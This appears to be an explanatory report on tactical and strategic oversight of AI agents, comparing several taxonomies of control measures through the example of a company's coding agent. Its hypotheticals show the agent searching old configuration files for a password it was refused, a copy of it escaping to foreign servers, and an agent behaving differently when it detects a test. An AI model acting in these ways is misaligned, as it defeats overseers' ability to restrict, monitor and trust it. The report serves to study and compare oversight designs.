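# Tactical and strategic controls on advanced AI

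## What are tactical and strategic controls?

Tactical and strategic controls are two broad ways to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system in check. Tactical controls involve watching what the system does and stepping in when an action looks wrong. Strategic controls involve deciding beforehand which systems may exist, what each one is for and what it has the power to do.

A control (also called an "oversight measure" below) is any measure people use to prevent, stop or correct what an AI system does. A tactical control applies to particular actions or runs, without changing the system's purpose or powers. A strategic control determines which systems exist, what they are for, what powers they have and who may change any of these.

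Writers on AI have not agreed on these terms. Eric Drexler used the pair in a 2019 report to sort decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) ranks goals from lower to higher levels, and other authors make similar distinctions using other terms. The definitions above are therefore working definitions, and other authors may use the same words differently.

### One agent and six controls

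An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own, usually with a language model that reads the result of each step and chooses the next. Suppose a software company gives an agent four days to find out why the company's data-processing program is slow and to build a faster version. The agent has a command line, a web browser and access to the company's code. It reads and edits the code, installs the software it needs and runs experiments. Six controls apply to this agent.

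| Control | How it works | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An engineer must agree before the agent takes a risky action, such as deleting data | Tactical |
| Permissions | The agent's account reaches one code repository and a few servers, and nothing else | Strategic, architectural |
| Monitor | A separate program watches the run and can halt it | Tactical |
| Release gate | The company may not train the agent's model further, use it or release it until stated conditions hold | Strategic, institutional |
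| Withdrawal | An outside auditor or regulator can have the company take the model out of service | Strategic, institutional |
| Compute limit | States cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model | Strategic, institutional |

On the third day, the agent realizes that its experiments would finish sooner on another team's servers, and it asks for the password. The engineer on approval duty can refuse. If the agent then searches old configuration files for the password, the monitor may catch the search and halt the run. Narrow permissions take effect earlier than either of these controls. If the agent's account can't reach those files or servers, the search finds nothing, whether or not anyone notices it.

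The other three controls don't deal with the password. The release gate concerns whether the company should have had this model doing four days of research with little supervision. The withdrawal power matters after an incident, when somebody outside the company has to decide whether the model may stay in use. A compute limit is even further removed from the password, since it affects which models anyone trains.

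Setting an agent's permissions is generally a strategic control. An administrator who removes the agent's web browser, for example, changes what it can do on every later run. Refusing a single password request is tactical, because the agent remains exactly as powerful as before and can ask again tomorrow. Some decisions concern both a power and a single run, as when an administrator opens one folder for one afternoon. A workable rule is to call a grant tactical if it ends with the run and strategic if it outlasts the run. A decision's importance doesn't help classify it, since a single refusal could avert a disaster and many permission changes are trivial.

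Strategic controls are architectural when people build them into the design of the system or its surroundings, as the company does with the agent's permissions. They are institutional when they work through an organisation, a law or an agreement between states. Architectural controls often depend on institutional ones. People in the company chose the agent's permissions and can loosen them, so the limit is only as firm as the rule about who may change them.

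An overseer is the person, group or machine that checks the system. For this agent, the engineer, the monitoring program and the auditor are all overseers, though they see very different things. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, distinguishes an AI's local environment, the setting in which people run it, from the broader environment, the rest of the world it could affect. The repository and the permitted servers make up this agent's local environment, while the company's customers and the open internet belong to the broader one. Permissions are partly meant to keep the agent's effects within the local environment.

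### Where the words come from

Managers and soldiers used this vocabulary long before anyone applied it to AI, and they used it differently. Much of the management usage goes back to Robert Anthony of Harvard's business school, whose *Framework for Analysis* (1964) split an organisation's planning and control into three processes. Strategic planning means deciding on changes to the organisation's objectives, to the resources it will use to reach them and to the policies for those resources. Management control means ensuring that managers obtain and use resources effectively and efficiently within that framework. Technical control, the lowest of the three, covers activities for which someone can work out, at least roughly, the best relation between inputs and outputs. Each process sets the guidelines for the one beneath it, though Anthony conceded that "one shades into another".

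His example of technical control is a stockroom. If managers know the demand for an item, the costs of making and storing it, the production time and the loss from an unfilled order, they can calculate the right stock level, and reasonable people will accept the answer. The system handles individual events in real time by rules a programmer could put into a computer, and people deal with the exceptions. He contrasts this with the company's legal department, where management has to judge how much legal advice is right because no formula gives the answer.

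Anthony thought that a good technical control system could give much more assurance than a management control system can. That assurance depends on having a standard against which to compare performance, as the stockroom does. Tactical controls on AI also deal with single events as they happen, but the engineer who approves the agent's actions mostly has no such standard. Whether a rewrite of the scheduling code is wise is closer to the kind of question a legal department faces. Her decisions are as narrow in scope as those in the stockroom, but they require the kind of judgement that Anthony assigned to management control.

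He also warned against computer systems that would show senior managers the current status of every activity. Managers need to know whether a process is going to plan and, if it isn't, where the problem is. The same presumably holds for an auditor who must decide on withdrawal and will see summaries of thousands of runs. The quality of those summaries therefore limits the quality of the strategic decision.

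Anthony expanded his scheme into a book, *Planning and control systems* (1965), in which he called the lowest level "operational control". Writers on production planning who adopted the scheme renamed the middle level "tactical planning", and strategic, tactical and operational became the usual order in business. A current textbook chapter, OpenStax's *6.2 Planning*, assigns strategic planning to top management, tactical planning to middle management and operational planning to supervisors who deal with current work.

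Military usage reverses the last two levels. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security controls for companies, traces the military scheme to a 1982 US Army field manual, which put an operational level between strategy and tactics. The Army has since split the strategic level in two. *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* (Jones, 2025) explains that the Army now recognises national strategic, theater strategic, operational and tactical levels, and regards all of them as conceptual, without fixed boundaries. The military order also appears in a business text, Lumen Learning's *What you'll learn to do*, in which a company president decides to build a new headquarters (strategic), a project manager draws up the schedule and budget (operational), and a contractor directs the workers on site (tactical).

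| Rank | Anthony in 1964 | OpenStax | Lumen Learning | US Army, as Jones describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Strategic planning | Strategic | Strategic | National strategic, theater strategic |
| Middle | Management control | Tactical | Operational | Operational |
| Lowest | Technical control | Operational | Tactical | Tactical |

The reversal can seriously mislead readers of a safety document. Suppose the company reports that it has "strengthened the operational controls" on its agent. A reader with a business degree will think of the controls that act while the agent works, such as the approvals and the monitor. A former military officer will think of the level above, which covers how many reviewers are on duty, which runs go ahead this month, and how the company divides its attention among them. If the company hired a scheduler and left the monitor unchanged, the first reader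 will believe in an improvement that didn't happen. Anthony's point about assurance can be misread in the same way. Someone who remembers it as "operational control gives the most assurance" and then reads a text that uses the military order will attribute to the middle level a reliability that Anthony claimed only for the lowest.

Time frames don't resolve this. OpenStax gives tactical plans a horizon of less than a year and Lumen Learning gives tactical control a year or less, so they agree on the length of "tactical" but not on its rank. They disagree on both for "operational", which means current work in OpenStax and covers decisions over one to two years in Lumen Learning.

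Even the top level is contentious. *Strategy and what it means to be strategic* (2021), a review of the management literature, describes a widely acknowledged confusion over what counts as "strategic", and proposes a "grand tactical" class to help resolve it. In computer security, NIST, the US standards institute, has contrasted a "tactical, system-by-system approach" to risk with one that starts from the organisation and works down to its missions and then its information systems. This resembles the distinction between tactical and strategic controls on AI but is coarser, because NIST counts a decision about one whole system as tactical, whereas it can be strategic under the definitions above.

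Because this report uses only two classes, the order of the lower levels doesn't matter. "Tactical" here has its military meaning, the level nearest the action. "Operational level" appears below only in descriptions of three-level schemes, where it is usually the lowest level in management and the middle level in military usage.

### Control and oversight

The literature on human supervision of AI makes a different distinction, between control and oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize laws and standards, including the EU's AI Act, for relying on "human oversight" without making clear what it is. They reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures taken after the fact, at the level of policy and governance, or both, which detect failures, remedy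 them, or give people incentives to avoid future ones.

A programmed limit on what a system may do is control by this standard. Liability for harm and a right to appeal an automated decision to a human reviewer are oversight. Some cases combine the two. When software flags an anomaly and a person then steps in, the flag is oversight and the intervention is control. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control.

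Whether a control is part of a system or separate from it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. This could be a machine overseen by a separate person, or a single system of people and machinery that contains its own control. The agent's monitor can also be described either way. Manheim and Homewood grant that the choice is up to management, but they think it matters because it can affect how a company runs the system in practice.

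Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight groups the six controls differently from the tactical–strategic distinction. They would class both approval and permissions as control, though one is tactical and the other strategic. The release gate, the withdrawal power and the compute limit are governance, which they exclude from control, so all three would count as oversight. That is a slightly strange category for a compute limit, which is about as preventive as a measure can be. The groupings differ because Manheim and Homewood classify measures by timing and by the layer of the organisation that acts, whereas the tactical–strategic distinction classifies them by what a decision settles.

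Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both oversight and control. This report uses "control" in the broad sense defined at the start, which likewise covers both a treaty and a halt button. The definition is deliberately broad because the interesting comparison is between what a treaty can assure and what a halt button can, but it risks counting too many things as controls. Manheim and Homewood describe automated processes in which a person approves decisions that the system has in effect already made, which they call a "veneer of human oversight". An approval step counts as a control on the agent only if the engineer can refuse and the agent's work then stops.

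### What it means to outperform an overseer

An agent can outperform its overseers in the speed, quality, range or volume of its work. The capability gap is how far the agent is ahead of them at a given task.

Speed is a problem because harm may occur before anyone can react. The agent can edit a file and run it in seconds, while an engineer may need ten minutes to read the edit. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for any person to supervise. Engineers set its limits in advance, which they can do because they understand the system thoroughly.

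Quality is a harder case, because the agent's code is better than anything the engineer could write, and perhaps better than she can judge, so extra time may not help. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers very often don't understand what a change will do. Developers can still use tests and formal proofs. Even a mediocre model working freely in a large old codebase would raise the same problem.

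Gaps in range and volume look less serious. The agent may draw on networking, statistics and hardware design within an hour, while the engineer knows only one of these well. Or it may make four hundred edits a day, any one of which she could easily check, but she can't check them all. When the gap is only in volume, the agent is no better than she is at any single edit, so more reviewers would close it. More reviewers would close a gap in quality only if some of them were better than she is.

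The gap also depends on who is checking and what they are checking. A monitoring program can keep pace with the agent but fail to recognize the purpose of its actions. A regulator considering whether to withdraw the agent doesn't have to write better code than it does, but she does have to know whether it is safe to leave in service, and much of her evidence will come from people who face the gap directly.

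### Guarantees and test records

A guarantee is a claim that a bad outcome cannot happen, or that its probability stays below some bound, under stated assumptions. If the company runs the agent on machines with no network connection, it can guarantee that the agent will not send customer data over the internet. This assumes that the machines really have no connection and that nobody carries the data out by hand, so anyone who doubts the guarantee knows what to inspect.

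A good test record is a different kind of evidence. Suppose the company puts the agent through 300 trial tasks and sees no forbidden action. If the runs are independent and share one failure rate, a rate of 1% would produce a clean record only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But the test doesn't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly ten failures a year if the company runs the agent 1,000 times a year.

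The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble the trials. That assumption could fail if the agent gets a new tool or an unfamiliar task, or if it behaves differently when it detects a test. The 300 clean runs would contain no sign of these problems. So a test record can support a guarantee only if this assumption holds, and the tests do not establish that it does.

Programmed limits also rest on assumptions that can fail. Manheim and Homewood argue that such a limit suffices without human oversight only if its designers have formalised all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limit has to hold. Engineers do this routinely for simple machinery, but nobody has shown how to do it for an open-ended agent with a web browser. Manheim and Homewood mention research towards provable claims about an AI's effects, which would need a reliable model of the world in which it acts.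 They add that the most advanced systems may pose risks that no one has yet identified. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but advise against treating control or oversight as sufficient for safety in other systems.

Their practical remedy is to make companies justify each measure in writing. A developer should state which risks the measure addresses, what people do in it, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. Reporting that there is a human in the loop is not enough. For the agent's approval step, the developer might record that it can fail because the engineer is tired by the third day or approves an edit she does not understand.

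## How have oversight measures been classified, and do the classifications agree?

Researchers have classified oversight measures in at least seven ways since 2014, and the classifications don't agree. Most of the disagreement arises because researchers were addressing different problems and so divided measures by different features: what a measure acts on, what part a person plays in it, when it takes effect, which layer of an organisation is responsible for it, or what level of decision is behind it. Two readers can therefore agree on every fact about the software company's agent and still classify its monitor differently.

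### What a measure acts on

The oldest of the seven schemes is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how people could get a machine far more intelligent than themselves to act in their interests. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists his methods in two classes. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection gives it goals that suit the people who built it.

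Capability control has four subclasses. Boxing contains the machine, either physically or by restricting the information it can exchange with the world. Incentives make it depend on a reward that humans control. Stunting limits it to inferior hardware or data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection also has four subclasses: programming ethical principles into the machine, teaching it to stay within certain constraints, giving it a procedure for choosing better moral rules, and adding intelligence to something already benign, such as a human brain.

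The agent's permissions are a box in this sense, and its monitor is a tripwire. A treaty limiting training compute resembles stunting, except that it covers every developer rather than a single machine. Any of the six example controls that fit this classification fall under capability control. Training the agent to leave other teams' passwords alone would be motivation selection.

Incentives are an odd fit, because a reward works only if the AI wants it. Carlsmith's classification suits them better. It separates control over an AI's motivations from control over its options. People can change those options by blocking ways for the AI to go rogue (roughly, to seek power that nobody gave it) or by improving what it gets from cooperating. A reward does the latter and leaves the AI's motivations unchanged.

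People can close off an AI's rogue options by limiting its capabilities or by hardening its environment, whether local or broader. Carlsmith also separates oversight, meaning the parts of an environment that exist to notice and respond to bad behaviour, from everything else that makes the environment harder to exploit. The agent's monitor is oversight, like the guards in a prison, while its permissions, like the bars, only make the environment harder to exploit. Both are local, but oversight can also be broad, as when somebody monitors computing use worldwide for signs of rogue AI.

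Carlsmith uses "capability" more narrowly than Bostrom does. If a company puts a model that is excellent at hacking on a machine with no network, Bostrom's scheme counts this as capability control. In Carlsmith's terms, this changes the model's environment but not its capabilities. So a company that reports "strong capability controls" may mean that its model can't hack, or that it can hack but has nothing within reach, in which case safety depends on keeping the model isolated.

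Chin and colleagues also divide environments in two, using nearly the same terms as Carlsmith but drawing the line differently. Their proximate environment is whatever a system is meant to act on, and their wider environment is whatever else can influence the system. For a thermostat, the room is proximate and the weather outside is wider. Carlsmith's distinction concerns how far an AI's effects might spread, while theirs also concerns where disturbances come from. For example, a stranger's email that tricks an agent comes from Chin and colleagues' wider environment, while an email the agent sends to a stranger reaches Carlsmith's broader environment.

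### What part a person plays

Other schemes classify oversight by the human's role. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission distinguished three roles: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, use the same three, along with "human out of the loop", to decide how much freedom AI should have in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure.

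Under one proposal, nobody would be in the loop when software balances the load on a grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. Built-in safeguards would be used instead. Predictive maintenance would run by itself while a supervisor on the loop watches and can interrupt. Restoring service after a failure may do serious damage if it goes wrong, so a person in the loop would have to approve it first. A person in command would set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation.

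Sharma and Pursiainen label the role of the person in command "strategic", and it is the closest thing to a strategic control in their scheme. But they recommend it for crises and disaster recovery, and the role includes both setting safety limits in the months before a blackout and making hard trade-offs during one.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the loop is a poor metaphor and that the difference between being "in" and "on" the loop is causal. A person is in the loop if the decision process can't produce a decision without her contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare her to a gate. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. They call this role corrective and compare her to a switch.

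At level 5 of an older scale of automation levels, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind. If the engineer on approval duty goes to lunch, an agent at level 5 waits with its request to delete some data, while an agent at level 6 deletes the data when the time for a veto runs out.

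Baum and Laux conclude that required approval isn't oversight. By their definition, an overseer is ready to monitor a process and intervene in it from outside, whereas someone whose signature the process needs is part of it. Their concern is partly legal. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many people read as requiring a human in the loop. A clerk who signs everything could satisfy that wording but wouldn't provide the effective oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues adopt the scheme in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) and write that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

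This seems right about the clerk but harsh on an engineer who reads each request carefully and refuses the bad ones. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, so she is part of the process when she signs and oversees it when she considers whether the agent has gone wrong. They do worry about combining the roles, because an engineer who has spent three days helping the agent along may have lost some critical distance. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or showing the engineer where her judgement departs from independent benchmarks. In practice, then, "approval isn't oversight" mostly means that the company can't cite the engineer's signatures as evidence that anyone is overseeing the agent.

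A person can also have different roles for different parts of one system. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but she can only influence emergency braking by adjusting the settings beforehand. Saying that an agent has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete without specifying which decisions this covers. The engineer, for example, is in the loop for deletions but not for the hundreds of edits that nobody classed as risky.

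Baum and Laux also ask whether the overseer forms her judgement independently of the machine, a question the other schemes leave out. A judge may weigh a computed risk score against her own reading of the case. But an intensive care clinician who has long used an AI warning system may have learned to identify patients in danger the way the system does. She can still override an alert, but she may miss the same cases the system misses. The engineer runs the same risk if she learned how the data-processing program works from the agent's explanations.

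### When a measure takes effect

Baum and Laux divide corrective roles by timing. In synchronous oversight, a person watches in real time and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, she reviews logs daily or weekly, and her corrections affect only future decisions. In anticipatory oversight, she sets boundaries before the system runs.

A review is synchronous if the reviewer can stop an edit before it takes effect, however long the review takes. For example, the review is synchronous if the company holds the agent's edits for a week so that a reviewer can remove the bad ones before the rest go live, but asynchronous if the edits go live immediately and she reads them ten seconds later.

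Anticipatory oversight is the closest of the three to a strategic control. Its boundary is unclear because every design choice restricts what a system does later. Baum and Laux count a limit as anticipatory oversight only if people exercise it during the system's service life, aim it at a particular deployment, and can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. The agent's permissions qualify if an administrator adjusts them after checking the access logs each month. The same permissions would count only as design if somebody fixed them on the first day and nobody could revisit them.

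Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that overseeing agents requires anticipatory oversight. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. She gains nothing by delegating if she reviews every reply, but if she reviews only the general pattern, she may learn too late that the agent has revealed an unpublished result. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for escalation, let the agent work, inspect its logs and justifications, and then revise the rules. People still intervene during the run when an escalation condition is met.

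This follows Thomas Sheridan's account, in which people supervise automated machinery by planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. As automation grows, monitoring becomes harder, and more of the supervisor's useful work shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Baum and colleagues note that Singh and Szajnfarber, in another recent taxonomy, describe a similar role, which they call "human over the loop".

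Classifying oversight by its timing gives little indication of whether it leads to corrections. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students over three months, work they class as asynchronous oversight. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before it changed what students saw, and used it to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. According to Baum and Laux, a person is on the loop only if her intervention can change a decision or the process that produces it, and for much of the term the tutors barely met that condition. Eight tutors on one course can't show how common this is, but any company could have people reading its agent's logs while nobody acts on their comments.

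### Which layer is responsible

In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020) were concerned that an autonomous weapon could hit the wrong target without any human being answerable for the error. They thought the debate focused too narrowly on one operator and one device, so they divided control into a technical layer (the machine), a socio-technical layer (the people who work with it) and a governance layer (the institutions that supervise them). They then divided each layer into before, during and after deployment, which gives nine boxes. When they filled the boxes with the Dutch military's existing control instruments, they found at least two gaps.

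In *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2022) explains how the boxes connect. Before deployment, people translate values into norms for the weapon's users, and those norms into technical requirements. During deployment, they monitor the weapon's behaviour at the governance level and verify it at the technical level. Afterwards, a forum can hold the users to account, and its findings should inform the norms for the next deployment. Verdiesen treats the middle box, which covers people and machine together during deployment, as a black box. In the software company, this box contains the engineer's approval of the agent's requests. Her scheme therefore offers least on that approval, which is the control Baum and Laux analyse most closely.

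*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also uses layers, but to divide up the overseers. Its main example is a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers the AI's performance over many cases, as when a developer notices that its accuracy is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Broader measures, including the law itself, surround all three layers. Overseers can pass problems between layers, so a radiologist who keeps finding the same error can alert the developers.

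The scheme comes with a template in which an organisation writes down who monitors what and who may intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring revealed a risk that neither of the two designated overseers would take responsibility.

The three layers don't form a single scale from tactical to strategic. Real-time and systemic oversight differ in whether people deal with one output or many, while compliance oversight differs from both in where its standards come from. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance officers as monitoring in real time, and their example of a compliance measure, an order to retrain the model, is also their example of a systemic one. This is harmless in a template that helps an organisation name the people responsible. Verdiesen and colleagues' layers don't form such a scale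 either, because a government committee that approves one drone flight belongs to the governance layer even though it decides on a single action.

### How high the decision is

Only one of the seven schemes, by Chin and colleagues, uses strategic, tactical and operational levels, and it ranks goals and decisions rather than controls. It follows the management order, with "operational" at the bottom. Strategic decisions are long-term, abstract and hard to prove wrong at the outset. Tactical decisions support them and are better defined, and operational decisions are largely procedural and easy to check. The scheme places "ideals" above all three levels. These are the missions, visions or ultimate ends that the strategic goals serve.

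The software company's ideal might be to deserve its customers' trust. A strategic goal would be to become the most dependable processor of their data, a tactical goal to make the program faster by the end of the year, and an operational goal to rewrite the scheduling module this week.

Chin and colleagues built this ranking to explain what people lose when they "lose control" to AI. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control therefore always belongs to somebody and exists at some level, and people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. In one of their examples, a delivery company sets routes and bonuses, and its drivers decide how to drive. If a driver ignores his route, the company has lost control of one truck for a day but may still deliver every parcel on time. Similarly, the engineer could miss the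 agent's search for a password while the company keeps its full power to take the agent out of service.

The claim more or less follows from the definition, and Chin and colleagues offer it as an observation, without experimental evidence. They also point out that some lower-level goals are critical to the higher-level goals they serve. If the agent uses the password to publish customer records, for example, the company loses both the week's work and its customers' trust. So a loss of control at a low level needn't spread upwards, but the scheme doesn't prevent it from doing so.

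The labels Chin and colleagues use also don't match the two-class vocabulary. The engineer's refusals and the monitor's halts are tactical controls in this report but operational decisions in their scheme. Permissions are strategic here but seem to be tactical in their ranking.

### The six controls under each scheme

Behind the seven schemes are five questions about a measure.

| Question | Where it appears | Possible answers |
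|---|---|---|
| What level of decision is behind it? | Chin and colleagues | Strategic, tactical, operational |
| How far does it reach? | Carlsmith | Local or broader environment |
| When does it act? | Baum and Laux; Verdiesen and colleagues | In advance, during, afterwards |
| Who acts, and in what role? | The loop positions; Baum and Laux; Verdiesen and colleagues; Gaube and colleagues | Gate or switch; user, developer, compliance officer, institution |
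| Does it work on the system or its surroundings? | Bostrom, in part; Carlsmith | Capabilities, motivations, environment |

The next table classifies the company's six controls. None of the authors discussed these examples, so the entries are inferences from the authors' definitions, and some controls could reasonably fit other categories.

| Scheme | Approval | Permissions | Monitor | Release gate | Withdrawal | Compute limit |
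|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Boxing, loosely | Boxing | Tripwire | No clear subclass | No clear subclass | Close to stunting |
| Loop positions, as in Sharma and Pursiainen | In the loop | In command | Out of the loop, or on it if a person handles alerts | In command | In command | In command, loosely |
| Verdiesen and colleagues | Socio-technical, during | Technical, before | Technical, during | Governance, before | Governance, during or after | Governance, before |
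| Carlsmith | Local oversight | Local hardening | Local oversight | Capabilities (training), environment (use) | Broader oversight | Capabilities |
| Gaube and colleagues | Real-time | Systemic, when people revise them | Technology for the real-time layer | Compliance or broader layer | Compliance | Broader layer |
| Baum and Laux | Constitutive | Corrective, anticipatory | Corrective, synchronous, if a person acts on it | Outside the scheme | Corrective, asynchronous | Outside the scheme |
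| Chin and colleagues | Operational | Tactical | Operational | Tactical, serving a strategic goal | Depends on whose goals | Tactical, serving a strategic goal |

Many of the differences across a column are only verbal. "Tripwire", "local oversight" and "technical, during" can all apply to the monitor because they describe different features of it.

One substantive difference between the classifications is whether a program can be an overseer. Bostrom's tripwires are automatic by definition, and Carlsmith counts automated review as oversight. Baum and Laux, and Gaube and colleagues, define oversight as something that people do, perhaps with technical help. If a monitor halts an agent's runs by itself and nobody reads its alerts, the agent has oversight in Carlsmith's sense but not in theirs, so a company could truthfully report that the agent has oversight or that it has none.

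The approval step is another such case. It looks like a clear example of real-time oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense, since the engineer can stop a single action before it does harm. Yet Baum and Laux deny that approval alone is oversight. Both also co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, so this can hardly be a disagreement between rival schools. The hospital example starts from a person who monitors and intervenes, whereas the causal scheme starts from a signature, which someone could give without thinking.

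The schemes also differ in coverage. Baum and Laux deal with systems in service, so their scheme has no place for the compute limit. The release gate fits only if the process in question changes from the agent's editing to the company's decision to release the model. A manager who must sign off on a release is outside the first process but is a gate in the second. Bostrom's subclasses cover what people might do to a machine but not which institution decides to do it, so the release gate and the withdrawal power fit none of them. An auditor who reviewed the company using only one of these schemes could easily overlook two of its six controls.

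In the bottom row, a compute limit agreed between states is not strategic in Chin and colleagues' terms, even though it is one of the highest-level controls. They reserve "strategic" for things that are abstract and hard to falsify, and a compute limit is useful only if it is a definite number that inspectors can check. For them, the strategic goal would be something like keeping dangerous models out of the world, and the limit is a means to it. The definition used here classifies a decision by what it settles, so a compute limit counts as strategic because it settles which systems may exist.

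Withdrawal has no fixed entry in that row because Chin and colleagues tie control to a particular person or group. Losing the model may end a long-term plan for the company, while the regulator may treat the withdrawal as one of dozens of procedures that month.

### One shutdown, several classes

A shutdown raises most of these disagreements at once. Suppose the company uses its model only for this one job, and on the third day the agent stops. The monitor may have caught the agent searching for a password, or a regulator may have reviewed last month's incidents and ordered the company to take the model out of service. In both cases, the same processes end on the same machines, and the effect is equally local.

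The monitor's halt is still tactical, synchronous and part of the real-time layer, provided that somebody is watching the monitor. The regulator's order is strategic, asynchronous and a matter of compliance. In practice, the engineer can read the log, change the instructions and restart the agent after the monitor's halt, but she can't restart it after the regulator's order until somebody outside the company agrees.

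An observer couldn't tell the two cases apart by watching only the machines. She would also have to know who gave the order, why, and who may reverse it. Calling a halt button a "strategic control" because a regulator might one day press it confuses the button with the authority to make the halt permanent. Similarly, in Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist overrides one output, a clinical lead suspends the AI for certain conditions, and a governance committee limits it to certain groups of patients. On a given day, any of the three may keep the AI's finding from being used for a given patient.

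### Is scope one dimension or several?

Level, reach, timing and rank seem to change together across the six examples. Refusing a password request is a minor decision by one engineer about one action on one set of machines, while a compute limit is a major decision by many states, years in advance, about every developer. This makes it easy to talk, as people often do, as if controls lay on one scale from small and local to large and strategic.

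However, a measure's level does not determine its reach, or vice versa. Narrowing the agent's permissions is strategic but local. Tactical measures with a broad reach are rarer. Suppose a copy of the agent escapes to rented servers abroad, and a cloud provider that monitors for rogue AI finds it and ends that one job. The provider has acted far beyond the local environment without deciding which systems may exist. The password refusal is tactical and local, and the compute limit is strategic and broad, so all four combinations of level and reach are possible.

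Whether a control is tactical or strategic also doesn't depend on its timing. Permissions and withdrawal are both strategic, but permissions take effect in advance and withdrawal usually comes after something has gone wrong. The engineer's refusal and undoing a bad edit are both tactical, but the refusal comes before the action and the undoing comes after it. Rank doesn't determine the type of control either, since a director may refuse a single request and a junior administrator may grant access that lasts for years.

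Controls could still be placed on a single line by measuring scope as the number of future actions that a decision affects. A refusal affects one action, a permission affects every later run, and a compute limit affects whatever anyone trains, so the order mostly matches intuition. But the number depends on how widely people use a system as much as on the control, so a permission setting on a popular agent could rank above a national law on a rarely used one. The measure also groups together controls that fail in different ways. A monitor and a set of permissions may cover the same thousand runs, but the monitor fails if it doesn't recognise what the agent is doing, while the permissions fail if they allow something they should block.

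Scope includes at least two things, the level of a decision and the reach of its effects. Timing is a third feature, and people often mistake it for level because strategic decisions tend to come first. Who acts, and whether the measure works on the system or its surroundings, aren't matters of scope, but they largely determine how a control can fail. "Tactical" and "strategic" describe only level, so a company explaining its halt button to a regulator also has to say which machines the button affects, whether it works before the damage is done, and who can switch the agent back on.

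## Can people keep strategic decisions while machines take tactical ones?

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people can hand fast tactical decisions to machines and keep the strategic ones without falling behind competitors who hand over both. The report describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of one all-purpose agent, but readers can assess most of this argument without accepting that view.

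Drexler accepts that competition will push people out of many tactical decisions, but he thinks the pressure weakens as decisions become more strategic. He was responding to the common worry that, if machines decide better than people, companies that leave decisions to people will lose to companies that don't, and machines will take over one kind of decision after another until they run everything.

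He sorts decisions by how urgent they are, how high the stakes are and how clear the criteria are. So a routine grant of lasting access to a server probably wouldn't be strategic in his sense, though it is under the definition above.

### The argument step by step

1. When machines make better decisions than people, counting both speed and quality, competition pushes people to let machines decide.
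2. In tactical tasks, speed can be critical. Computers already react faster than people when they control vehicles or launch defensive missiles, and an army or a trading firm that does without them may lose.
3. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and sometimes ambiguous criteria. A strategy guides actions over a long period, so its quality matters more than the speed of choosing it.
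4. A machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People can therefore use its abilities and still make the choice themselves.
5. Giving up the choice as well brings growing risks for shrinking benefits, unless people are highly confident that the machine will choose as they would wish.
6. Senior decision-makers will therefore probably keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

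Drexler's conclusion is a prediction about incentives. He thinks substantial incentives to routinely give up strategic control "seem unlikely", which leaves room for exceptions. The prediction also doesn't imply that people who keep their authority will use it well. For example, a board could keep all its formal powers and still approve whichever option its adviser puts first.

The newsletter Understanding AI has similarly predicted that AI will make tactical decisions in war, much as Waymo's driverless cars make second-by-second driving decisions, while generals still decide which part of the battlefield to fly to and what kinds of targets to attack. A reader objected that this assumes a limit on how intelligent AI can become. Drexler's version doesn't need such a limit, because it allows for a machine that is a better strategist than any general, provided that the general loses little by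 choosing from the machine's suggestions.

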